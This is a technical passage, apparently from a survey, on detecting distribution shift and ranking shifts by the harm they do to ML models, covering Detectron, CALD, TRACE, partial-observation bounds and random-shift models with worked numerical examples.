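Estimating accuracy from average confidence can fail even under pure covariate shift. Suppose a model has 90% confidence on two equally common kinds of input, and is right on about 99% of the first kind and 81% of the second. It is calibrated on the training distribution, because its overall accuracy there is also 90%. If only the second kind occurs in deployment, average confidence stays at 90% while accuracy falls to 81%. Reweighting the labelled training data would reveal this drop, because those data include the model's mistakes on the second kind of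 input.

### Training models to disagree on the new inputs

Instead of relying on a model's own confidence, we can test how firmly the training data determine its predictions. If another model fits the training data equally well but gives different answers on the new inputs, the training data are not enough to tell us which model is right. Ginsberg and colleagues use this idea in a test called Detectron, which works as follows:

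1. Take the deployed classifier f, its labelled training data and a small set of unlabelled deployment inputs.
2. Train a new classifier of the same type to predict the training labels correctly but to disagree with f on the deployment inputs.
3. Train further classifiers in the same way, each time using only the deployment inputs on which no earlier classifier has disagreed with f.
4. Calculate the disagreement rate, which is the share of deployment inputs on which at least one new classifier disagrees with f.
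5. Repeat the process with new inputs from the training distribution, and raise an alarm if the disagreement rate in deployment is significantly higher.

The training loss in step 2 has two parts. For labelled training examples, it is the usual cross-entropy, −log of the probability the new classifier gives the correct class. For deployment inputs, it is −log of the probability the new classifier gives a class, averaged over every class except the one f predicts. If f predicts "cat" and the other classes are "dog" and "horse", this second part is lowest when the new classifier gives "dog" and "horse" a probability of one half each.

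Disagreement must not reduce accuracy on the training data. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore give each of the q deployment inputs a weight of 1/(q + 1), so that disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more training example right.

Ginsberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently reliable difference in disagreement rates implies a covariate shift. For example, suppose we count a new classifier's disagreements on ten unseen inputs from each distribution. If there is no shift, the count is higher for the deployment inputs at most 41% of the time, because ties are possible. A higher probability means that the distributions differ. The proof requires deployment inputs that the new classifier has not trained on, which would mean splitting an already small set. The practical test therefore measures disagreement on the same inputs used in training, and does the same for the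 comparison set. They report that the test detects shifts better than earlier methods on images and tabular data, particularly with as few as ten deployment inputs.

The theorem concerns whether a shift is present, and the disagreement rate does not estimate harm. Suppose the new classifiers can disagree with f on 60% of inputs after one shift and 30% after another. The training data then leave more of f's predictions open to doubt after the first shift. But f could be right about all of the disputed inputs after the first shift and wrong about all of them after the second. Ranking shifts by disagreement is therefore closer to ranking them by possible harm than by actual harm.

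### CALD

Detectron trains new classifiers for each test, which does not suit prior-fitted networks. These networks are large pretrained models for tabular data that take a labelled dataset as part of their input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Nguyen and colleagues designed a monitor for them called Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD), which briefly adjusts only the decoder, the last few layers of the network.

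CALD needs a small set of labelled examples from the training distribution, called anchors. The main experiments used 128 anchors and 128 unlabelled inputs per batch. For each batch, CALD records the model's predictions, then adjusts the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchors' labels correctly while disagreeing with the recorded predictions. It then measures the loss on the anchors and resets the decoder.

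A low anchor loss is evidence of a shift. If the batch resembles the anchors, changing the predictions on the batch also disrupts the predictions on the anchors, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can change one set of predictions without much effect on the other. For a small learning rate η, one step changes the anchor loss by about

−η(‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_e)

where g_a is the gradient of the anchor loss and g_e is the gradient of the disagreement loss. When the two aims conflict, the product g_a · g_e is negative and the anchor loss falls more slowly or even rises.

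To set the threshold, CALD first runs this procedure on K batches from the training distribution. It raises an alarm if a deployment batch's loss is below the α-quantile of these K losses. Without a shift, the deployment loss is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 losses, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1). With K = 50 and α = 0.05, this is about 7%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN and TabICL, on the 14 shifts described earlier. Seven used ordinary tabular data, and seven used images or text that other pretrained networks had converted into numerical features. The table gives simple averages of their results at the same false-alarm rate as before, about 5%. The gradient-based detector, GradOrth, measures how much of an input's internal representation lies in the main directions of the training data.

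| Detector | Alarms on the 7 harmful shifts (%) | No alarm on the 7 benign shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95 | 57 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77 | 47 |
| Confidence | 95 | 45 |
| GradOrth | 76 | 64 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94 | 17 |

With TabICL, CALD detected harmful shifts as well as confidence did and raised fewer alarms on benign ones. With TabPFN, CALD missed most batches from two harmful shifts, and GradOrth did about as well as CALD on harmful shifts and better on benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that TabPFN's decoder, which is roughly a tenth the size of TabICL's, may be too small to separate subtle shifts between groups. They conclude that no other detector balances catching harmful shifts and ignoring benign ones as well as CALD does, but the averages support this more clearly for TabICL than for TabPFN.

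Two features of the experiment make these figures less certain. CALD's learning rate varied by dataset and was chosen using batches from the known shifts, so the false-alarm bound does not cover these results. The bound does cover a fixed learning rate, and Nguyen and colleagues report similar average performance with one. The division into harmful and benign shifts also depends on the sample size. The limit of 4.8 points is √(ln 20/N) with N = 1,280 test examples. With twice as many examples, the limit would be 3.4 points, and two of the benign shifts, with drops of 4.4 and 4.5 points, would count as harmful.

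### Does a stronger signal mean more harm?

A detector can find shifts by separating shifted batches from unshifted ones, but to rank them, its signal must also grow with harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by making two shifts gradually more severe. In a synthetic problem, they rotated the boundary between two classes. In photographs of birds, they increased the share of birds on unusual backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land. In both tests, as the model's accuracy fell, CALD got steadily better at telling shifted batches from unshifted ones, going from chance to perfect separation.

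These tests compare different amounts of the same change. In the harmless shift described earlier, where the data moved parallel to the boundary, CALD rarely raised an alarm at 0.7 standard deviations but did at 2.1 and 7.1. A large harmless shift can therefore give a stronger signal than a small harmful one.

The same problem appears in real data. The next table gives the signal gap, which is the average anchor loss for unshifted batches minus the average for shifted ones. A negative accuracy drop means that accuracy rose after the shift.

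| Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Signal gap, TabPFN | Signal gap, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes Readmission | −2.34 | 0.352 | 0.085 |
| Credit Default | 2.81 | 0.269 | 0.012 |
| Folktables | 3.12 | −0.004 | 0.025 |
| Bank Marketing | 4.37 | 0.058 | 0.155 |
| Camelyon17 | 8.91 | 0.069 | 0.180 |
| Covertype | 83.52 | 0.163 | 0.468 |

For TabPFN, Diabetes Readmission has the largest gap, even though it is the only one of these shifts that improved accuracy. Its gap is five times as large as the gap for Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by almost 9 points. The rank correlation between the gap and the drop in accuracy is −0.43 for TabPFN and 0.83 for TabICL.

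The TabICL result looks promising, but six shifts are too few to establish it, and Nguyen and colleagues chose four of them because CALD had reacted to benign changes. The gap also tends to grow with the learning rate, which varied between datasets, so some of the differences in the table may come from the learning rate. Each shift belongs to a different task, so the table does not show how well CALD would rank several shifts for one model and task.

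CALD's signal can differ from the harm because it responds to changes anywhere in the input distribution, while harm depends only on where the model makes mistakes. In Diabetes Readmission, the training data are emergency hospital admissions and the deployment data are planned ones, so almost every variable has a different distribution. TabPFN was more accurate on the planned admissions and slightly more certain of its predictions. But these patients differ enough from the anchors that TabPFN could change its predictions for them with less effect on the anchors.

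Even when CALD is right not to raise an alarm, the lack of one can be misleading. On Adult Income, where accuracy rose by more than 9 points, CALD raised no alarms even though the anchor losses perfectly separated shifted from unshifted batches. The shifted batches had higher losses, and CALD reacts only to low ones. This reversal occurred in four combinations of model and dataset, and the shift was benign in all four. It might mean that the new inputs are easier, but CALD also used its lowest learning rate in all four cases, so the cause is unclear.

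The theory behind CALD does not settle whether shifts can be ranked without labels from deployment. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the average anchor loss is lower after a shift if the model represents the deployment inputs in directions nearly perpendicular to those of the anchors. They argue that this happens when the two distributions hardly overlap. They checked the condition on ten benchmarks, and none met it. The conflict between the two gradients was weaker after the shift on nine of the ten, so the mechanism seems to be real even where the theorem does not apply. But the theorem predicts only that a gap exists, not that a more harmful shift has a larger gap.

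Nguyen and colleagues propose a monitor that raises an alarm only if CALD detects a shift and average confidence has fallen by more than a set amount. Requiring both can remove false alarms but cannot add any. Shifts would be ranked by the fall in confidence, and CALD would only confirm that a shift has occurred. They prove that the fall in confidence approximates the drop in accuracy when the deployment data are a mixture of training data and extremely unfamiliar inputs that all receive the same prediction. The proof also requires the model's confidence in that prediction to match how often the prediction is correct, which nobody can check without deployment labels.

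### Ranking model updates instead of shifts

*TRACE* also produces a score for possible harm, but the score concerns a different decision. As noted earlier, it compares an old model with one retrained on shifted data, and measures both on the original distribution. It limits the size of the difference by a sum of four terms:

|risk_P(new) − risk_P(old)| ≤ G_old + G_new + D + S

G_old and G_new are the differences between each model's average loss on its own training sample and its risk on the distribution that sample came from. D is the difference between the two models' average training losses. S is the difference between the new model's risks on the original and shifted distributions.

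S is the absolute size of the shift's harm to the new model. *TRACE* puts an upper limit on S using the Wasserstein bound described earlier, which does not distinguish harmful shifts from helpful ones. It estimates how quickly the loss changes with the input from a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the loss gradients on real examples, so the limit can be too low if the loss changes faster elsewhere.

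*TRACE* also defines a simpler score, computed from the covariate shift and the average difference between the two models' outputs on the new data. In experiments on synthetic data and images, this score correlated strongly with the size of the change in risk on the original distribution. People can use it to decide which updated models need more testing before replacing the old one.

*TRACE* is less suitable for ranking shifts by their harm to a model already in use. Suppose a hospital retrains on data from shift 1 and replaces f with g, which raises the risk on the original distribution from 0.135 to 0.165. *TRACE* analyses this change of 0.03, which would be the same for any other shift that led to the same replacement, however much that shift harmed f. Retraining in this setting also requires labelled examples from the shifted distribution, which the hospital could use to measure the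 harm to f directly.

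## When can shifts be ranked if only part of each is observed?

The previous section dealt with missing deployment labels but assumed that we could see every input in full, which we often can't. A hospital may record its patients' ages but not whether they smoke, or publish only averages, or treat kinds of patients who never appear in the training data. Many deployment distributions then fit what we know, and a model's risk may differ between them. We can rank two shifts only if the same one is worse in every case that fits what we know.

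### Ranges of possible harm

To apply this rule, we find the lowest and highest harm each shift could do, given our observations and assumptions. One shift is worse than another if its lowest possible harm is above the other's highest. As before, we can compare deployment risk instead of harm.

Suppose a hospital group plans to use model f at two new sites. The model's error rates are 0.05 on a, 0.10 on b and 0.40 on c. The hospital group knows only that the share of a, which was 0.5 in training, is 0.30 at the north site and 0.25 at the south site. If q is the unknown share of c at a site, b makes up the rest, and f's risk is 0.085 + 0.3q at the north site and 0.0875 + 0.3q at the south site.

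We can bound q by assuming a limit on the density ratio. If no ratio exceeds 2, the share of b is at most 0.6 and the share of c is at most 0.4. q is then between 0.10 and 0.40 at the north site and between 0.15 and 0.40 at the south site.

| Largest density ratio allowed | Risk at the north site | Risk at the south site | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.085 to 0.295 | 0.0875 to 0.3125 | None |
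| 2 | 0.115 to 0.205 | 0.1325 to 0.2075 | None |
| 1.5 | 0.160 to 0.175 | 0.1775 | South is worse |

The ranking here depends almost entirely on the assumption. Types b and c together made up half of the training data and make up 0.75 of inputs at the south site, so at least one of them has a density ratio of 1.5 or more. A limit below 1.5 therefore contradicts the data, and any limit above about 1.52 makes the ranges overlap. The observed shares can never show that a limit is high enough. For example, shifts 1 and 2 from earlier both have a share of 0.30 for a, and both exceed the limit of 1.5. If the north site had undergone shift 1, f's risk there would be 0.205, and the ranking in the last row would be wrong.

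### Limits on the difference

Comparing separate ranges can miss a ranking, because it allows the worst case at one site to occur together with the best case at the other. Sometimes we know that this can't happen. Suppose the two sites serve the same region, so c makes up the same unknown fraction k of the patients who are not of type a. The risk at the south site minus the risk at the north site is then

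0.0025 + 0.015k

The difference is positive for every k, so the south site is worse. With a density ratio limit of 2, k lies between 0.20 and 0.53, and the difference is between 0.0055 and 0.0105. The separate ranges for f's risk still overlap, at 0.127 to 0.197 for the north site and 0.1325 to 0.2075 for the south site.

The same method works for inputs that never occur in training, where there is no finite density ratio to limit. Suppose a model's training data contain no children. At one clinic, adults add 0.15 to the model's error rate and 10% of patients are children. At another, adults add 0.17 and 12% of patients are children. The model could be right or wrong about all of the children, so its error rate is between 0.15 and 0.25 at the first clinic and between 0.17 and 0.29 at the second. These ranges overlap, so they don't determine which clinic is worse. But if the model has the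 same error rate u on children at both clinics, its overall error rate is higher at the second by 0.02 + 0.02u, which is positive whatever u is. The assumption that u is the same would fail if one clinic treated mostly infants and the other mostly teenagers.

### When only averages are available

Hospitals often publish averages instead of individual records. Suppose types a, b and c correspond to severity scores of 0, 1 and 2. The average score is 0.7 in training, 1.1 after shift 1 and 0.9 after shift 2. If we know only these averages and that no density ratio exceeds 2, f's risk could be anywhere from 0.1675 to 0.205 after shift 1 and from 0.1325 to 0.195 after shift 2. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell which shift leaves f with the higher risk.

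The share of a doesn't separate these shifts either, because it is 0.30 after both. But the share of a and the average score together determine the exact risk. If b and c make up 0.70 of the inputs and the average score is 1.1, the share of c must be 0.40, so the risk is 0.205. For shift 2, the same calculation gives a share of 0.20 and a risk of 0.145. Two statistics are enough here because there are only three types of input. Real inputs have far more possible combinations, so a few averages usually leave a wide range of possible risks.

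For linear regression, we sometimes can't even determine from averages whether a shift helps. If another school in the exam-marks example publishes only the variance of each subject, and both are 1.25 as before, the covariance could be anything from −1.25 to 1.25. The sum of r/λ, which determines the error of least squares, is then 3.125 − 1.5 × covariance, so it could be anywhere from 1.25 to 5, compared with 2 without a shift. This range is the same for every school with these two variances, so we can't rank them.

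### Unseen directions in regression

Tripuraneni and colleagues' condition for ordering two shifts is that the ratio of the shifts' overlap coefficients never decreases across the full set of training eigendirections. Observing only some of these directions can rule out an order but cannot establish one, because the ratio could decrease among the rest.

The training variances are again 3, 1 and 0.25, but now we can observe only the strong and middle directions. Shift C has overlap coefficients of 2 and 1 in those directions, and shift D has 1 and 2. The ratio of C's coefficient to D's is 2 in the strong direction and 0.5 in the middle one, so D can't be the easier shift. C is easier only if the ratio in the weak direction is at most 0.5 and C's total variance is no larger than D's. Otherwise the two shifts are incomparable under this condition.

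The unseen direction can also reverse the order of the actual errors. In the observed directions, the sum of r/λ is 1.67 for C and 2.33 for D. Each unit of variance in the weak, unseen direction adds 4, so C is worse for least squares if its variance there exceeds D's by more than 0.17.

When many directions are unseen, knowing the total variance may help, since subtracting the observed part gives the hidden variance. Suppose the hidden variance is 0.5 and lies in directions with training variances between 0.01 and 0.25. For least squares, it adds between 2 and 50 to the sum. For ridge regression with k = 1 and negligible noise, it adds only between 0.32 and 0.49, because the method shrinks the coefficients in these directions to a fifth of their true size or less. We may therefore be able to rank two partly observed shifts for ridge regression but not for least squares.

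### How dropping a variable changes the kind of shift

So far we have known how often f is wrong on b and on c. Suppose instead that nobody recorded whether a patient was type b or type c, even in training. We would then know only that f is wrong on 22% of patients who are not type a. This figure rises to 27% after shift 1 and falls to 19% after shift 2, because the hidden mix of b and c has changed.

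If f predicts that everyone is healthy, these percentages are also the rates of illness. When all three types are recorded, the illness rate for each type stays constant, so both changes are covariate shifts. If b and c are recorded as one group, that group's illness rate changes, which is conditional shift. Reweighting by the share of a then gives a risk of 0.169 for both changes, but the true risks are 0.205 and 0.145.

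*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) gives an example with a single continuous input X. In training, 30% of cases are positive. X follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1.5 for positive cases and at 0 for negative ones. In deployment, X follows a single bell curve centred at 2.5, and the probability of a positive label at each value of X stays the same. From Tasche's formula, about 76% of deployment cases are positive. If we record only whether X is above 1.5, and assume that the share of positives on each side of 1.5 is unchanged, we estimate about 64%. Moving the threshold changes this estimate, but no threshold gives the correct share.

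Tasche also proves that covariate shift is certain to hold for simplified inputs only if they are sufficient, meaning that they predict the label in training as well as the full inputs do. This result assumes that every kind of deployment input occurs in training. If a discarded detail would have helped to predict the label, some shift can change how common that detail is among inputs that look the same once simplified, which changes their label distribution. The same applies to learned representations that discard information. A shift in class frequencies alone remains one after any simplification, because if the inputs within each class keep their distribution, their simplified versions do too.

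We can still compute a range for f's error rate if we limit how much the hidden mix can change. Suppose the density ratio within the group that is not of type a lies between 2/3 and 1.5. If we know the error rates for b and c, f's error rate in the group is between 18% and 28%. If we don't know what the hidden types are, it is between 14.7% and 33%, because an unrecorded variable might perfectly separate f's mistakes from its correct predictions.

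### Different shifts with the same observed inputs

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, examine the case where two shifts look identical in everything that people record. Their example predicts a label Y from two recorded variables, C₂ and X:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁ also affects the label but is unobserved, so X is a useful proxy for it, just as a laboratory measurement can be a proxy for a patient's underlying condition. C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

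Now suppose extra noise with a variance of 4 affects either C₁, because patients' underlying conditions have become more varied, or X, because the laboratory has become less accurate. Either way, the variance of X rises from 3 to 7 and nothing else about the recorded variables changes, so the joint distribution of C₂ and X is the same whichever variable the noise affects. The table gives the squared error, calculated from Zuo and Wang's formulas, for two linear predictors fitted to unshifted data.

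| | Predictor using C₂ only | Predictor using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise added to C₁ | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise added to X | 2 | 2.5 |

The predictor that includes X does better than the one that omits it when the noise affects C₁, but worse when the noise affects X. We couldn't tell which case we are in from unlabelled data on C₂ and X, however much we had. Both changes would be covariate shifts if C₁ were recorded, so this is the same problem as with the merged types b and c.

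Zuo and Wang tested the consequences with a method that learns from labelled data in several environments which variables to use in a new one. It chooses them based on summaries of the new inputs, such as means, variances and correlations. In 1,000 simulation runs where the noise could enter through either C₁ or X, the method chose each predictor equally often in both cases, so its error was always between those of the two fixed predictors. The same happened when the mean of C₁ or of X shifted instead.

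The method did better when the possible shifts had different effects on the recorded inputs. These shifts moved the mean of C₁ or added noise to C₂ or X, and the method's average error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using X and 3.38 for never using it. Zuo and Wang prove that, in linear models of this kind, the means and covariances of the inputs determine the best set of variables if any two changes with the same effect on the recorded inputs also have the same effect on the label's mean and its covariance with the inputs. Judging whether the shifts that may occur meet this condition requires outside knowledge.

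Shifts can sometimes be ranked even when their cause is ambiguous. Suppose the variance of X rises by 4 at one site and by 8 at another, and each rise could come from noise in C₁, noise in X, or any mixture of the two. The error of the predictor using only C₂ is then between 2 and 6 at the first site and between 2 and 10 at the second, so we can't rank the shifts for that predictor. The predictor using both C₂ and X has errors of exactly 2.5 and 3.5, so the second shift harms it more. Its coefficient on X is ½, and at that value equal amounts of noise in C₁ and in X happen to add the same amount to the error.

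Limits on the effect of unrecorded factors can also help in training. Sahoo and colleagues (2025), cited by Zuo and Wang, assume these factors have a bounded effect on who enters the data, and train a model to do well in the worst case within that bound.

### Predicting the size of the hidden part

The ranges above depend on limits we have to choose. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, suggest basing these limits on the observed shift. They analysed two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites in total. For each pair of sites, they predicted the experimental result at one site from its participants' recorded characteristics (such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology) and the full data from the other site.

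A 95% prediction interval should contain the actual result in about 95% of cases. Intervals that assumed no shift contained it too rarely. Intervals that assumed pure covariate shift and adjusted for the recorded characteristics also contained it too rarely, under both adjustment methods tested. Conditional shift between the sites was therefore common, even though the laboratories had tried to run identical experiments.

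But the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift after both were standardized. A standardized shift is roughly the change in an average divided by the standard deviation of the quantity averaged. For conditional shift, that quantity is the part of the outcome that the recorded characteristics don't explain. Suppose covariate shift moves a result by 0.02 and conditional shift moves it by 0.06. If the explained part of the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the unexplained part has one of 1, the standardized shifts are 0.10 and 0.06, so the covariate shift is now larger.

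Jin and colleagues then built intervals by assuming that the standardized conditional shift is no larger than the standardized covariate shift. These intervals contained the results often enough. Intervals based on the worst possible conditional shift did too, but they were much wider, and setting the size of the worst case required data that would not be available in practice.

A model of random shifts can explain the pattern. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, describe a version in which the space of inputs and labels consists of J small cells of equal probability. The shift multiplies the probability of each cell by an independent random weight W, which averages 1, and then rescales the total to one. For any quantity fixed in advance, the difference between its averages in a training sample of size m and a deployment sample of size n has approximately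 the variance

(1/m + 1/n + δ²) × (variance of the quantity), where δ² = Var(W)/J

δ is the same for every quantity, whether it involves inputs, labels or both, so we can estimate it from the inputs and use it to predict how far an average that depends on the labels is likely to have moved. In experiments, conditional shift can be smaller than the shift in inputs because the researchers control who receives the treatment, so the random changes don't affect treatment assignment.

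Jin and colleagues restrict the pattern to settings where differences between sites arise from many small, unplanned causes, which limits its use for ranking. Their counterexamples are one site recruiting students while another recruits middle-aged people, and researchers deliberately changing the experimental materials. The tests of CALD include a similar shift, from emergency to planned hospital admissions, and the noise in Zuo and Wang's example also has a single cause.

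The bound is also on the standardized size, but harm depends on the raw size. In the example with 0.02 and 0.06, the conditional shift is smaller after standardization but still moves the result three times as far. This may partly explain why conditional shift usually dominated in the tabular data of Liu and colleagues, who measured it in points of accuracy.

The pattern predicts how large the hidden part may be but not its direction. To see the effect on f, we can treat its risk as the average to predict. Suppose we record only whether a patient is of type a. This variable has a standard deviation of 0.5 in training, so its standardized shift is 0.4 at the north site and 0.5 at the south site. The part of f's 0–1 loss that it leaves unexplained has a standard deviation of 0.33. If the conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift, f's risk is 0.169 ± 0.13 at the north site and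 0.1775 ± 0.17 at the south site. The south site's larger covariate shift widens its range without clearly raising it, so we can't rank the two sites. If the standardized shifts were 0.05, the ranges would be only ±0.017, and we could rank two sites whose reweighted risks differed by 0.04.

### Later tests of the pattern

Jin and Rothenhäusler assume that a shift has a systematic part, which depends only on recorded variables, and a random part. They correct for the systematic part by reweighting. They treat the random part as extra variance and reduce it by pooling the inputs from both sites rather than by reweighting, because reweighting to match random fluctuations would make the estimate noisier.

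They tested this on three datasets with many sites, including one of the two replication projects from the earlier work and data from the US census. Their estimates consistently had lower squared error than those from standard weighting methods, and where the standard intervals had failed, theirs contained the true result more often. They had expected the shifts to be mostly random in one dataset, mixed in another and more complicated in the third, so the method seems to work somewhat beyond the conditions it assumes. The test shares two authors and a dataset with the earlier one, so the two are not fully independent. It also tests whether the random-shift model can improve estimates, but doesn't directly test whether covariate shift bounds conditional shift.

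*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) adopts the same kind of model after a diagnostic check. The differences between its training and deployment data approximately followed a bell curve, with more variance than sampling alone would produce. This is consistent with random shifts, but a variable left out of the check could still have shifted systematically.

None of these works ranks models' losses across sites. A model's risk is an average like the ones they cover, so the method could apply to it, but someone would have to test the method on shifts in machine-learning data.

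### Sampling error in the ranking

We usually estimate even the observed part of a shift from a sample. If the shares of 0.30 and 0.25 for type a come from 100 patients at each site, their difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.063. Two sites with these true shares would appear in the wrong order about one time in five. To make the difference twice its standard error, we would need about 640 patients at each site.

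The earlier ranking under a density ratio limit of 1.5 is even more fragile. If the true share at the south site is 0.26 instead of 0.25, f's risk there is between 0.174 and 0.177, which overlaps with the north site's range of 0.160 to 0.175. When a share is estimated from a sample, the ends of the resulting range are also uncertain. We should compute the range for every share within the margin of error and rank the sites only if their ranges never overlap.

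Estimates of a shift's size need the same care. For their measures of covariate and conditional shift, Chen and Xia prove concentration inequalities, which limit how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value. Estimates of δ from a few variables are especially imprecise. With five uncorrelated variables, the standard error of the estimate of δ² is about 63% of δ², even if the samples are so large that sampling error is negligible.

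The ordering condition for regression is very sensitive to sampling error because it must hold in every direction. For Gaussian inputs, a variance estimated from 200 examples has a standard error of about 10%. Suppose there are 20 directions, and the true ratio of two shifts' overlap coefficients rises by 5% from each direction to the next. With 200 deployment inputs from each shift, any two neighbouring ratios appear in the wrong order about 40% of the time. The chance that all 20 appear in the right order is practically zero, so we would almost always conclude that the shifts are incomparable. The sum of r/λ is much easier to estimate because the errors in different directions partly cancel. If every direction contributes equally, the standard error of the sum is about 2%.

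Larger samples don't remove the random shifts. Suppose we have 1,000 labelled examples from training and 1,000 from a deployment site, and δ² is 0.002. The difference in f's error rate then has a standard deviation of 0.022, whereas sampling alone would give 0.015. With unlimited data from both, the standard deviation would still be 0.015. This remaining variation is a real difference between the two populations, so it belongs in a ranking of them. But it is noise if we want to predict how the site will rank next year and the small causes behind it will have changed by then.

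Methods that learn from past shifts can also do poorly when samples are small. When Zuo and Wang gave their method five observations per training environment and very noisy labels, its average error was 3.96, worse than the 3.34 from always using X. With the same number of observations but less noise, it was slightly better than always using X.

Ranking many shifts at once makes errors more likely. Twenty sites form 190 pairs, so if all the sites were equally harmful, a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly rank nine or ten pairs on average. If each site's estimated risk also had a standard error of 0.02, the worst-ranked site would appear about 0.037 worse than average. A fresh sample from that site would show whether the difference is real.
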